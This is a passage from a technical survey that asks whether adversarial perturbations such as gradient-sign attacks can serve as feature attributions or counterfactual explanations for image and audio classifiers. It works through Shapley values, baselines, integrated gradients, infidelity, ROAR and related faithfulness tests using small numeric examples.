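Saturation distorts credit more when another feature is present. Suppose the model also adds 0.01·x₂, and the input is (2, 1). The features contribute 1 and 0.01. The gradient is (0, 0.01) and the sign step is (0, 1), so both give all the credit to x₂, which produces about 1% of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients tend to focus on irrelevant features in practice, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that gradient times input has the same weakness as the saliency map.

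A model can also be nearly flat at an input where a feature has contributed a lot. Sarpong and Commey use f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output has risen by 0.993 from a zero baseline but the slope is only 0.034. Gradient times input is therefore 0.034, about 3% of the feature's contribution. This score still passes the sensitivity axiom, which would rule out only a score of exactly zero. The sign of the gradient is 1, which gives the feature full weight. It stays at 1 for any positive slope, however small, and drops to 0 when the slope is zero, regardless of how much the feature contributed.

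Methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as integrated gradients, can avoid this failure. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also use a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe them as computing "discrete gradients", meaning differences from the baseline instead of slopes at the input. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass back through a network, but it does not avoid the failure because it still sends nothing back through a ReLU unit that is off at the input.

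### Credit for the attack instead of the prediction

Multiplying the sign step by the gradient gave effects of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001 in the four-feature model when ε was 0.1. These are also Shapley values, but for a different game, whose total is the 0.251 by which the attack lowered the score. Feature 1 gets about 80% of the credit for the attack but about 22% for the prediction. Both figures are fair by Shapley's axioms, so anyone who presents attack effects as an attribution has to state which total they divide.

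In a deep network, the effects of changing different pixels interact, so simple products no longer give exact shares of credit. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore treated the attack itself as a game to find out how much each region of an image helps to keep the attack small.

The method divides each image into an 8×8 grid, whose 64 regions are the players in the Shapley calculation. For each set of regions S, it masks the rest of the image so that the attack can change only S, then searches for a small perturbation that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. A region's Shapley value is the average reduction in the size of this perturbation when the attack can also change that region. In a picture of a bird, for example, the head gets a high attribution if the attack has to make much larger changes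 elsewhere when it can't change the head.

This calculation needs a cost for the empty set of regions, but no attack can succeed without changing anything. The researchers therefore added a border that the attacker could always change, making the image one-sixth wider and taller. The regions' shares then account for the difference in cost between attacking only the border and attacking everything. An exact calculation would need a separate attack for each of the 2⁶⁴ sets of regions, so the researchers sampled sets at random.

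They ran this with two kinds of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm, and the basic iterative method takes repeated sign steps under ℓ∞. They tested three networks on four collections of photographs, and compared the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results in two ways. One comparison used the Shapley attributions. The other used the magnitude of the perturbation in each region, meaning the square root of its summed squared changes. Each map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap (IoU) is the sum of the smaller values at each region divided by the sum of the larger ones. Identical maps score 1. Each cell below gives the overlap of the attributions, then that of the magnitudes:

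| | CelebA (faces) | CUB200-2011 (birds) | Pascal VOC (objects) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.749 / 0.668 | 0.729 / 0.526 | 0.743 / 0.577 | 0.739 / 0.567 |
| VGG-16 | 0.718 / 0.534 | 0.681 / 0.543 | 0.685 / 0.474 | 0.742 / 0.488 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.762 / 0.497 | 0.713 / 0.552 | 0.718 / 0.540 | 0.707 / 0.550 |

The attributions overlapped more than the magnitudes in all twelve cases, so the two attacks relied on similar regions even though they distributed their changes differently. But the means come from only 10 samples, and some of the magnitude overlaps varied widely, with standard deviations as high as 0.19. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would also overlap by about 0.5, because the smaller of two such scores averages ⅓ and the larger ⅔. By that rough standard, several of the magnitude overlaps are no higher than chance.

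When perturbation magnitudes were compared with the attributions for their respective attacks, the ℓ2 magnitudes usually looked similar, but the ℓ∞ magnitudes usually did not. In one portrait of a girl, the ℓ∞ perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, while the attributions concentrated on her face. The first-order argument predicts this for an ℓ∞ attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues judged these matches from pictures and reported no measurement of them, so the evidence is weaker than for the overlap between attacks.

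### Pixels that work together

In a further experiment, Wang, Lin and colleagues took finished ℓ2 perturbations and treated each changed pixel as a player. The reward for keeping a subset of the changes was the score of the attacker's chosen class minus the score of the true class. To estimate a pixel's share of the reward, they multiplied small portions of its change by the gradient and averaged the products over many partly perturbed images. This extends the linear model's product of change and gradient so that it no longer depends on the gradient at a single point.

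They then measured interactions between pixels by comparing the credit a group receives as a single player with the sum of its members' separate credits. They treated a large difference in either direction as a strong interaction. For example, two changed pixels might have little effect separately but together complete a curve that fools the network. The researchers divided each perturbation into components by repeatedly merging neighbouring pixels with strong interactions. To save computation, they began with blocks of 4×4 pixels.

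The components often didn't match anything a person would name. One covered a girl's neck, her hair and some unrelated areas. Components more often lay on the object in networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images. Wang, Lin and colleagues counted a component as foreground if most of its pixels lay on the object. In normally trained networks, 55.6% to 69.0% of components were foreground, compared with 78.6% to 90.4% in adversarially trained ones. The share rose in all six comparisons (three ResNets on two datasets). The images had already been cropped to the object, which probably raises all these figures, and the bird networks distinguished only 10 species.

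All six comparisons also showed a rise in the share of components that mainly lowered the true class's score instead of raising the wrong class's score. On Pascal VOC with ResNet-18, the share rose from 34.9% to 55.3%.

These results are a reason not to treat the size of a pixel's change as its share of the credit, even for the attack's own success. When pixels interact, part of the credit belongs to them jointly, and scoring each pixel separately requires some way of dividing that credit among them.

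### The choice of baseline

Wang, Lin and colleagues prefer Shapley values to gradients partly because a gradient describes a feature's influence in one context, while the Shapley value considers every combination of the other features. They also cite the proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms. But that proof applies only once somebody has chosen the game. Their own border shows how much choice this can involve: they had to invent a way of attacking an image without touching it, and they acknowledge that a different border width produces different perturbations and attributions. (The attributions varied less with these settings than they differed from the magnitudes.)

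For a model's prediction, the game depends on the baseline. In the four-feature example, suitable baselines can turn each of the rival attributions into a Shapley value:

| Baseline | Shapley values | Same as |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4, 1.5, −0.04, 0 | gradient times input |
| (−0.8, 2, 3, 4), one unit below x | 2, 0.5, −0.01, 0 | gradient |
| (−0.3, 1, −96, 5) | 1, 1, −1, 0 | sign of the gradient |
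| (0.1, 2.9, 4.1, 5), the attacked input | 0.2, 0.05, 0.001, 0 | effects of the sign step |

So the axioms alone can't rule out sign(g) for this prediction. The objection has to be that nobody would choose the baseline that produces it. That baseline sets each feature away from its actual value by one divided by the size of its weight, which is a hundred units for feature 3. It is tailored to the model to make the contributions equal, so it would have to change whenever the weights did.

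Other baselines are harder to dismiss. Sarpong and Commey return to f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) and change the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Integrated gradients then gives all the credit to x₂, the only input that now differs from the baseline, instead of splitting it equally. They consider both results valid answers to different questions. For images, they cite a study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, which found that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

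Black is a common baseline for images, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that black pixels then get no credit, because they don't differ from the baseline. In a picture of a blackbird, this removes much of the bird from the explanation, as gradient times input also does. Some researchers average the results for black and white baselines, and others use many training images as baselines. Either remedy again changes the cooperative game used to divide credit.

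When features vary together, replacing an absent feature with its baseline value can create an input that would never occur. The alternative is to average the model's output over realistic inputs that share the known features. But suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is always an exact copy of it. Knowing x₂ alone then predicts the output perfectly, so the Shapley value gives half the credit to x₂, which the model ignores. The dummy axiom still holds in that game because x₂ is informative, but the result would mislead someone debugging the model. Sarpong and Commey describe a lasting disagreement over which version to use and mention a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" that conflict even on simple examples.

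The original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed a theorem about dividing costs and took it to show that only methods that average gradients along paths satisfy a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem assumes total cost never falls when someone's demand rises, so nobody's share can be negative, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. They constructed a method that satisfies the same axioms but lies outside the class the theorem describes, and they repaired the claim by adding an axiom. Later proofs by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the case for integrated gradients less dependent on any one set of axioms, but all of these results still assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

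### What fair shares can't tell

Even with an agreed baseline, a fair division of credit may not help a user who wants to know how the output would respond if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. They proved that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, a user who relies on these methods' scores to predict that response can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

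A model with one feature shows the reason. Take f = 0.75x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output has fallen from 0 to −0.25, so any complete method must give the feature −0.25. The slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so raising x increases the output, but a user might conclude the opposite from the negative score. The score correctly accounts for the change since the baseline, which includes a fall that ends at x = 2/3.

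Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this by showing that a flexible enough model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score for the feature, because it can rise or fall as needed between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline. Their theorem is a worst-case result, but they also studied very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a. Under a condition on the baseline, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

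The plain gradient does better on this task. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can perfectly separate models that respond strongly to a feature from models that respond weakly, if the change is small enough. The sign step keeps only part of this advantage, since it preserves the direction of a feature's influence but not its strength.

The advantage was also limited in their experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. On simple tabular data, the gradient and other local methods could outperform SHAP and integrated gradients, which were close to random guessing. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing. Evidently, a gradient can be reliable for very small changes but not for changes of this size.

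Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying both completeness and linearity doesn't make a method informative about local behaviour. The two axioms are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. Later papers sometimes describe the theorem as showing that reasonable axioms contradict each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for instance, wrongly presents it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

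In a preprint, Caraker and colleagues present another impossibility result, about ranking features by their overall importance to a model. When two features are strongly correlated and otherwise interchangeable, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order. A ranking therefore cannot at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature above or below every other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. They recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie between features that remain interchangeable.

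The sign step also produces ties, which can remain after retraining. If two nearly identical features get weights of 2 and 0.5 in one model and 0.5 and 2 in the next, the gradient reverses their order while both signs stay positive. But averaging ties features only when neither ranks consistently higher across the models, whereas the sign step ties all features whose gradients aren't zero. In the four-feature model, it ties feature 2, which contributed 1.5, with feature 3, which contributed −0.04.

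## Whether the perturbation marks the features the model uses

An attribution that divides credit unfairly can still be faithful to the model. Adversarial perturbations do well on some faithfulness tests and badly on others, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Predicting the effect of a change

One test is to use the attribution to make predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, change the input at random, multiply each feature's change by its score, and add up the products. The sum should match the change in the model's output. The average squared error is the attribution's infidelity:

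INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here φ is the attribution, I is the random change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over these changes. Lower infidelity is better. Whoever runs the test has to choose the distribution of I.

In a linear model, f = w·x, the output changes by exactly I·w, so the error is I·(φ − w). Suppose the changes are isotropic, meaning that each feature's change has mean zero and the same variance σ², and that changes to different features are uncorrelated. The infidelity is then

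INFD(φ) = σ² · Σ(φᵢ − wᵢ)²

The gradient, φ = w, has an infidelity of zero. An attribution of all zeros predicts no change, and its infidelity is σ²‖w‖₂², the variance of the output change. An attribution can therefore explain up to 100% of this variance.

The sign of the gradient needs a scale before it can predict anything, so let φ = c·sign(w), and let k be the number of nonzero weights. Then

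INFD = σ² · ( c²k − 2c‖w‖₁ + ‖w‖₂² )

This is lowest when c = ‖w‖₁/k, the average magnitude of the nonzero weights. Substituting that value leaves an infidelity of σ²(‖w‖₂² − ‖w‖₁²/k), so the best-scaled sign vector explains a fraction

‖w‖₁² / ( k‖w‖₂² )

of the variance. In the four-feature model, with w = (2, 0.5, −0.01, 0), that is 2.51² / (3 × 4.2501), or about 49%.

The fraction is 1 if all the nonzero weights have the same magnitude, and it falls towards 1/k if one weight is much larger than the rest. For many weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, it is about 2/π, or 64%, because their average magnitude is √(2/π) times their standard deviation. In a linear model with such weights, the directions alone predict nearly two-thirds of the variance.

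Including weak features at full strength lowers the explained share. Dropping feature 3 from the sign vector raises the share from 49% to 74%, and keeping only feature 1, as the ℓ1 attack does, raises it to 94%.

These figures hold only for isotropic changes. Suppose the test instead picks one feature at random and sets it to zero. With the input (0.2, 3, 4, 5), feature 1 then changes by only 0.2, while feature 2 changes by 3. The table gives the share of the mean squared output change that each attribution explains, after the best rescaling:

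| Attribution | Isotropic changes | One feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, which is also the ℓ2 attack direction | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of the gradient | 49% | 37% |
| Feature 1 alone, the ℓ1 attack direction | 94% | 7% |

The ℓ1 direction does much better than the sign vector on one test and much worse on the other. If the only change tested is the gradient-sign attack itself, the sign vector scaled by 2.51/3 even predicts the fall of 0.251 exactly. Yeh and colleagues showed that, for a single fixed change, a score vector has the lowest possible infidelity if and only if it satisfies completeness for that change, and many score vectors do.

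In deep networks, the gradient doesn't always have the lowest infidelity, because the best attribution depends on which changes to the input one chooses to test. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is best in the limit, when the test changes one feature at a time by smaller and smaller amounts. For larger changes, the best attribution combines gradients taken between the original input and the changed ones. With a suitable distribution of changes, multiplying the best attribution by the input gives the Shapley values.

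### Small wiggles with steep slopes

The gradient can be a poor guide to larger changes because it exaggerates rapid variation in the output. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) break the model's output down into waves of different frequencies. They describe the gradient as a high-pass filter because differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency.

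For example, the one-feature model f = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is very nearly f = x, because the sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01. But its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of inputs. An attacker who starts at one of these inputs and follows the slope to raise the output would lower x, and with a budget of 0.1 the output would fall by about 0.1.

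"Frequency" here means how quickly the output varies as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer this as one reason plain gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Taking the gradient plays down slow variation and averaging suppresses rapid variation, so together they leave a band of middle frequencies that depends on the amount of noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that different amounts of noise can produce contradictory attributions in a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them. They also showed that the sign of the averaged gradient in integrated gradients can depend on how far the averaging extends, so a negative sign doesn't necessarily mean a negative contribution. This is a problem for the gradient-sign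 step, which keeps only the sign.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test an attribution is to delete the features it ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs. But deleting pixels from an image leaves a picture unlike any the network was trained on, and this alone can make it perform worse.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Evidently most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed because the altered pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

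Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the attribution.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, in both the training and the test images.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels removed. A good attribution should cause a larger drop.

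On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal and no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

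Squaring the plain methods' scores, without adding noise, made them perform slightly better than random removal. Squaring can reorder scores only if some are negative, so part of the original failure probably came from ranking strongly negative pixels last.

We can't learn much about the gradient-sign step from ROAR, because nearly all pixels tie when ranked by the size of the change, and breaking the ties at random gives a random order. The sign step should therefore match random removal. That would put it ahead of the plain gradient as Hooker and colleagues first ranked it and slightly behind the squared gradient, but this placing would hardly be evidence in its favour.

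### ROAR on adversarial perturbations

ROAR is informative only if the perturbation changes some pixels more than others. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019) used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 20 steps of size 0.01 on a small network, ResNet-8, trained on CIFAR-10. This PGD searched for the change that most raised the score being explained, whereas an attacker would normally lower it. To first order, the two perturbations have opposite signs but the same magnitudes, so they rank the pixels alike.

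Training a new network without the pixels that PGD changed most when attacking the original network reduced accuracy less than training one without the top pixels from any other ranking in this comparison.

The ranking improved when Khakzar and colleagues pruned the network before running PGD, which then marked more important pixels. For each image, they scored every neuron by its activation times its gradient, which estimates how much the output would change without it, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons. The ranking improved further as they removed more neurons, but the gradient of the pruned network did worse again when only 5% of the neurons remained.

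About half the neurons were inactive on a typical image. Removing only those improved the ranking, even though it doesn't change the prediction. It can't have changed PGD's first step, because an inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back. The inactive neurons must have worsened the ranking during later steps, after the perturbation had activated some of them. The attack was therefore partly using neurons that had played no role in the original prediction.

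The sign operation alone can't explain the poor result, because an ℓ2 attack doesn't use it. PGD's search didn't help much either. At the same level of pruning, the plain gradient did about as well in ROAR as PGD, with roughly a tenth of the computation.

Later work gives a reason to discount some of these scores. Khakzar and colleagues already suspected that ROAR favours smooth maps, since removing scattered pixels leaves parts of the object visible between them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. Two methods with smooth maps slightly outscored the paper's own method on CIFAR-10, but blurring that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. So a perturbation scattered over the image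 may score badly even if it marks relevant pixels. The bias doesn't obviously explain why pruning helped, unless pruning also made the maps smoother.

### Learning from the perturbation

Another experiment that year seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary photographs from adversarial perturbations.

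In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to find a small perturbation (with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10) that made a normally trained network choose that class. They then labelled each perturbed image with its target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks completely mislabelled. For example, a picture that is plainly a cat might have the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

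They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, what a person sees in the picture tells the network almost nothing about its label. With fixed targets, every class gets the label of the next one, so all cats become deer. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call cats deer in the test as well, and get them wrong. The test accuracies were:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of classes) |
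|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even with fixed targets, where the visible content is misleading, the new network scored more than 40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the class of ordinary photographs but that a small change to the image can reverse. They use "feature" to mean any function of the input, such as how furry an animal looks, rather than a single pixel.

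The patterns aren't specific to one network. When the researchers trained five other architectures on perturbations made with a ResNet-50, the architectures that learned most from them were also the ones the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged two complications. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random targets can come from ordinary visible features that leak into the perturbed images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

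*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirmed that networks trained on seemingly mislabelled images of this kind do well on ordinary ones. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit blind spots in one set of weights without adding or removing any pattern found in the data. A perturbation can therefore fool a model whether or not it contains a useful pattern.

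Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, even real ones, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

### Where the perturbation is and what it contains

Khakzar and colleagues found that the most perturbed pixels were dispensable, and Ilyas and colleagues found that a network could learn much of the task from perturbations. These results are compatible because ROAR only ranks pixels by how much they changed, ignoring whether each became brighter or darker, and a network learns from the pattern of brighter and darker changes.

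Suppose a faint checkerboard over the whole picture identifies a class. A perturbation that adds the checkerboard changes every pixel by the same amount, so ROAR could not use the size of the change to rank the pixels. Removing half the pixels would also leave enough of the checkerboard for a new network to detect. But a network trained on the perturbed images could learn the class easily.

Ilyas and colleagues also used a larger network, a perturbation budget five times as large, and a chosen wrong class as the target. These differences confound the comparison.

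A model with two features shows how the same perturbation can look good or bad depending on the test. Let the label s be +1 or −1, and suppose that

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

where n is random noise. With weights w = (1, −1), the model computes x₁ − x₂ = s, which is always right. It uses x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁.

A good learning method would find these weights. Ilyas and colleagues note that for two Gaussian classes with opposite means, the best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the positive class and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Here μ = (1, 0). If each feature also has a little noise of its own, so that Σ has an inverse, the formula gives weights almost exactly proportional to (1, −1).

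A gradient-sign step that raises the score is (+ε, −ε), which moves both features by the same amount. This matches the model, whose output depends equally on the two. The sign vector is also proportional to the weights, so it explains 100% of the variance in the infidelity test with isotropic changes. But x₂ alone contains no information about the label, so someone who read the perturbation as a list of evidence for the label would wrongly include x₂.

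We can now apply the other two tests, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. A new model trained without x₂ has an accuracy of about 84%, while one trained without x₁ has an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. ROAR therefore ranks x₁ far above x₂, although the original model weights them equally.

In the test of Ilyas and colleagues, we add the perturbation for a random target label to each example and train a least-squares classifier to predict that label. With unlimited data, the classifier learns weights proportional to (2, −3). On unperturbed examples it computes 2s − n, which has the right sign about 98% of the time. A new model can therefore learn nearly the whole task from the perturbations, including how to cancel the noise.

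Something similar happens in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Only four of their 16 features contained signal about the label, but all 16 shared a noise term. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they reached the informative features.

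Hooker and colleagues took the early fall as a sign that deletion without retraining is misleading. But a least-squares model will generally use the 12 other features to cancel the shared noise, just as the model above uses x₂. If so, the original model depended on them, while a retrained model can cancel the noise with the features that are left. ROAR measures how much removing features hurts a retrained model, which can differ from how much the original model uses them. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge, as a limitation of ROAR, that retraining changes the model.

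### Perturbations as an answer key

Some researchers instead use perturbations to test attribution methods. They reason that when an attack changes the prediction, the cause must lie in the part of the input that the attacker altered, and the attacker knows exactly which part that is.

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations in deep audio and image classifiers* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study by Göpfert and colleagues that confined each attack to one region of an image and tested whether several explanation methods could find that region. LIME, which hides random segments of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output, did best. Hoedt and colleagues objected that compact regions favour LIME because its explanations consist of compact segments, so they let their own perturbations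 spread.

Their main target was a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. They attacked an excerpt, used LIME to explain the new prediction, and took the three segments of the spectrogram that LIME ranked highest. They then applied the perturbation to only those three segments. If LIME had found the cause, the prediction should still have changed. It changed in 32% of cases when the attack hid singing, and in 41% when the attack made the network detect singing that wasn't there.

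Choosing the segments where the perturbation was largest worked better for almost every number of segments from 1 to 20, and a fraction of these segments was enough to change nearly all the predictions. The attack took sign steps, but it also penalized the perturbation's ℓ2 size and ran for up to 1,000 iterations, so the amount of change could differ between segments. Hoedt and colleagues also tested explanation methods on image networks attacked with sign-based PGD, and concluded that the methods often missed the most relevant regions in both kinds of data.

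This is some of the best evidence that the size of a perturbation can be informative, though only about the attack. In the four-feature model, feature 1 gets about 80% of the credit for the gradient-sign attack, but feature 2 still contributes most of the attacked input's score (1.45 out of 1.609, relative to a baseline of zero). Using the attack as ground truth for attributions would therefore mark a correct attribution wrong.

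The perturbation is the correct attribution only for a method that uses the original input as its baseline. LIME compares the attacked input with versions that have segments hidden, so when it misses the perturbation, its attribution may sometimes still be correct for that comparison. Not every miss can be justified this way, since a method that never finds the cause of a changed prediction isn't much use for debugging.

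### When tests disagree

Infidelity and ROAR are two of many tests of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare infidelity with two tests that use only the top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when those features are deleted, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only those features are kept, and a smaller fall is better. They show that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

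The four-feature model gives an example. The gradient has an infidelity of zero for isotropic changes, so it beats gradient times input. But suppose each method may select one feature. The gradient selects feature 1 and gradient times input selects feature 2:

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, isotropic changes | 100% | 16% |
| Fall in score when its top feature goes to zero | 0.4 | 1.5 |
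| Fall in score when only its top feature stays | 1.46 | 0.36 |

Both deletion tests prefer gradient times input. (The 16% is for the scores as they stand, without rescaling.)

Shanklin and colleagues consider "accurately represents the model's behaviour" an incomplete requirement, so they don't conclude that one of these tests must be wrong. The evaluator still has to decide which changes to the input matter, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that evaluators should base these choices on how the explanation will be used, where possible, and give the example of the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. ROAR falls outside their scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

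An attribution method can pass some other common checks without being informative. One check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the attribution changes, as it should if it describes the network. Khakzar and colleagues found that the plain gradient was among the methods whose attributions changed most, although it did badly in ROAR.

Another check is stability, which requires that similar inputs get similar attributions. Yeh and colleagues point out that an attribution that never changes would get a perfect score. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that stability tests can end up measuring the network's weaknesses. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the output changes that much,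 a faithful attribution ought to change too. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing attributions only between inputs that the model also scores similarly. This matters particularly when one of the inputs is adversarially perturbed.

Deletion produces unfamiliar inputs, and a possible solution besides retraining is to use a model trained from the start on text with missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which some words are hidden. Because its training included missing words, one can delete part of its input and observe the same model's response. This avoids ROAR's change of model, but it works only for models originally trained this way.

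## Perturbations read as counterfactual explanations

An attribution scores the features behind a model's prediction. A perturbation that changes the prediction shows how much the input would have had to change, and in what way, for the model to give a different answer. Read as a counterfactual explanation, the perturbation doesn't have to divide credit fairly or rank every pixel, so some objections to using it as an attribution no longer apply.

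### The case for this reading

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about the model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) lists the uses Wachter and colleagues intended: understanding the decision, contesting it, and knowing what to do differently next time.

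Counterfactuals also resemble the explanations people give each other. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) cites Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Miller concluded that everyday explanations say why one thing happened instead of another, mention only a few causes, and suit the listener. The loan example has all three features. A heatmap of 150,528 scores includes far more than a few causes and doesn't state the alternative outcome.

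Anyone who can query the model can also verify a counterfactual by entering the changed input and checking whether the prediction changes. This requires neither retraining nor choosing among faithfulness tests such as infidelity and deletion.

### The shared optimisation problem

Browne and Swift write a single problem for adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Given an input x, find the x′ that solves

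minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) ≠ class(x)

where d is a distance, such as the ℓ2 norm of x′ − x. An attacker or an explainer can also demand a particular new class, such as "loan approved".

This condition is awkward to optimise directly, so most methods replace it with a penalty. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the version that Wachter and colleagues used for a model with score f:

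minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here s is the target score, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. If a sigmoid converts the score into a probability, s = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, where the prediction changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack has the same structure, but its loss term drops to zero as soon as the model predicts the attacker's target class.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change instead, so their result may not be a counterfactual. In the four-feature model, a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.1 lowers the score from 1.86 to 1.609, which doesn't change the prediction if the model switches class at 0. The step becomes a counterfactual only if ε is large enough to change the prediction.

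### The nearest flip depends on the norm

Suppose the four-feature model does switch class at a score of 0. The score must then fall by 1.86, and the smallest change that achieves this depends on how the explainer measures size:

| Norm | Smallest change to the input | New input | Fall in score from features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.741, −0.741, +0.741, 0) | (−0.541, 2.259, 4.741, 5) | 1.482, 0.371, 0.007 |
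| ℓ2 | about (−0.875, −0.219, +0.004, 0) | (−0.675, 2.781, 4.004, 5) | 1.751, 0.109, below 0.001 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.93, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.73, 3, 4, 5) | 1.86, 0, 0 |

These are the best first-order attacks under each norm, made just large enough to bring the score to zero. The ℓ∞ row is a gradient-sign step with ε = 1.86/2.51. The ℓ2 row uses the step formula from the DeepFool attack, −f(x)/‖g‖₂² · g.

Each row describes the model correctly, but depending on the row, an applicant would hear that three things had to change equally, that one had to change a lot and another a little, or that a single change would have been enough.

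Under ℓ∞, the nearest counterfactual isn't unique, because feature 4 could also change by up to 0.741 without increasing the distance. A nearest counterfactual can therefore include a change to a feature that the model ignores.

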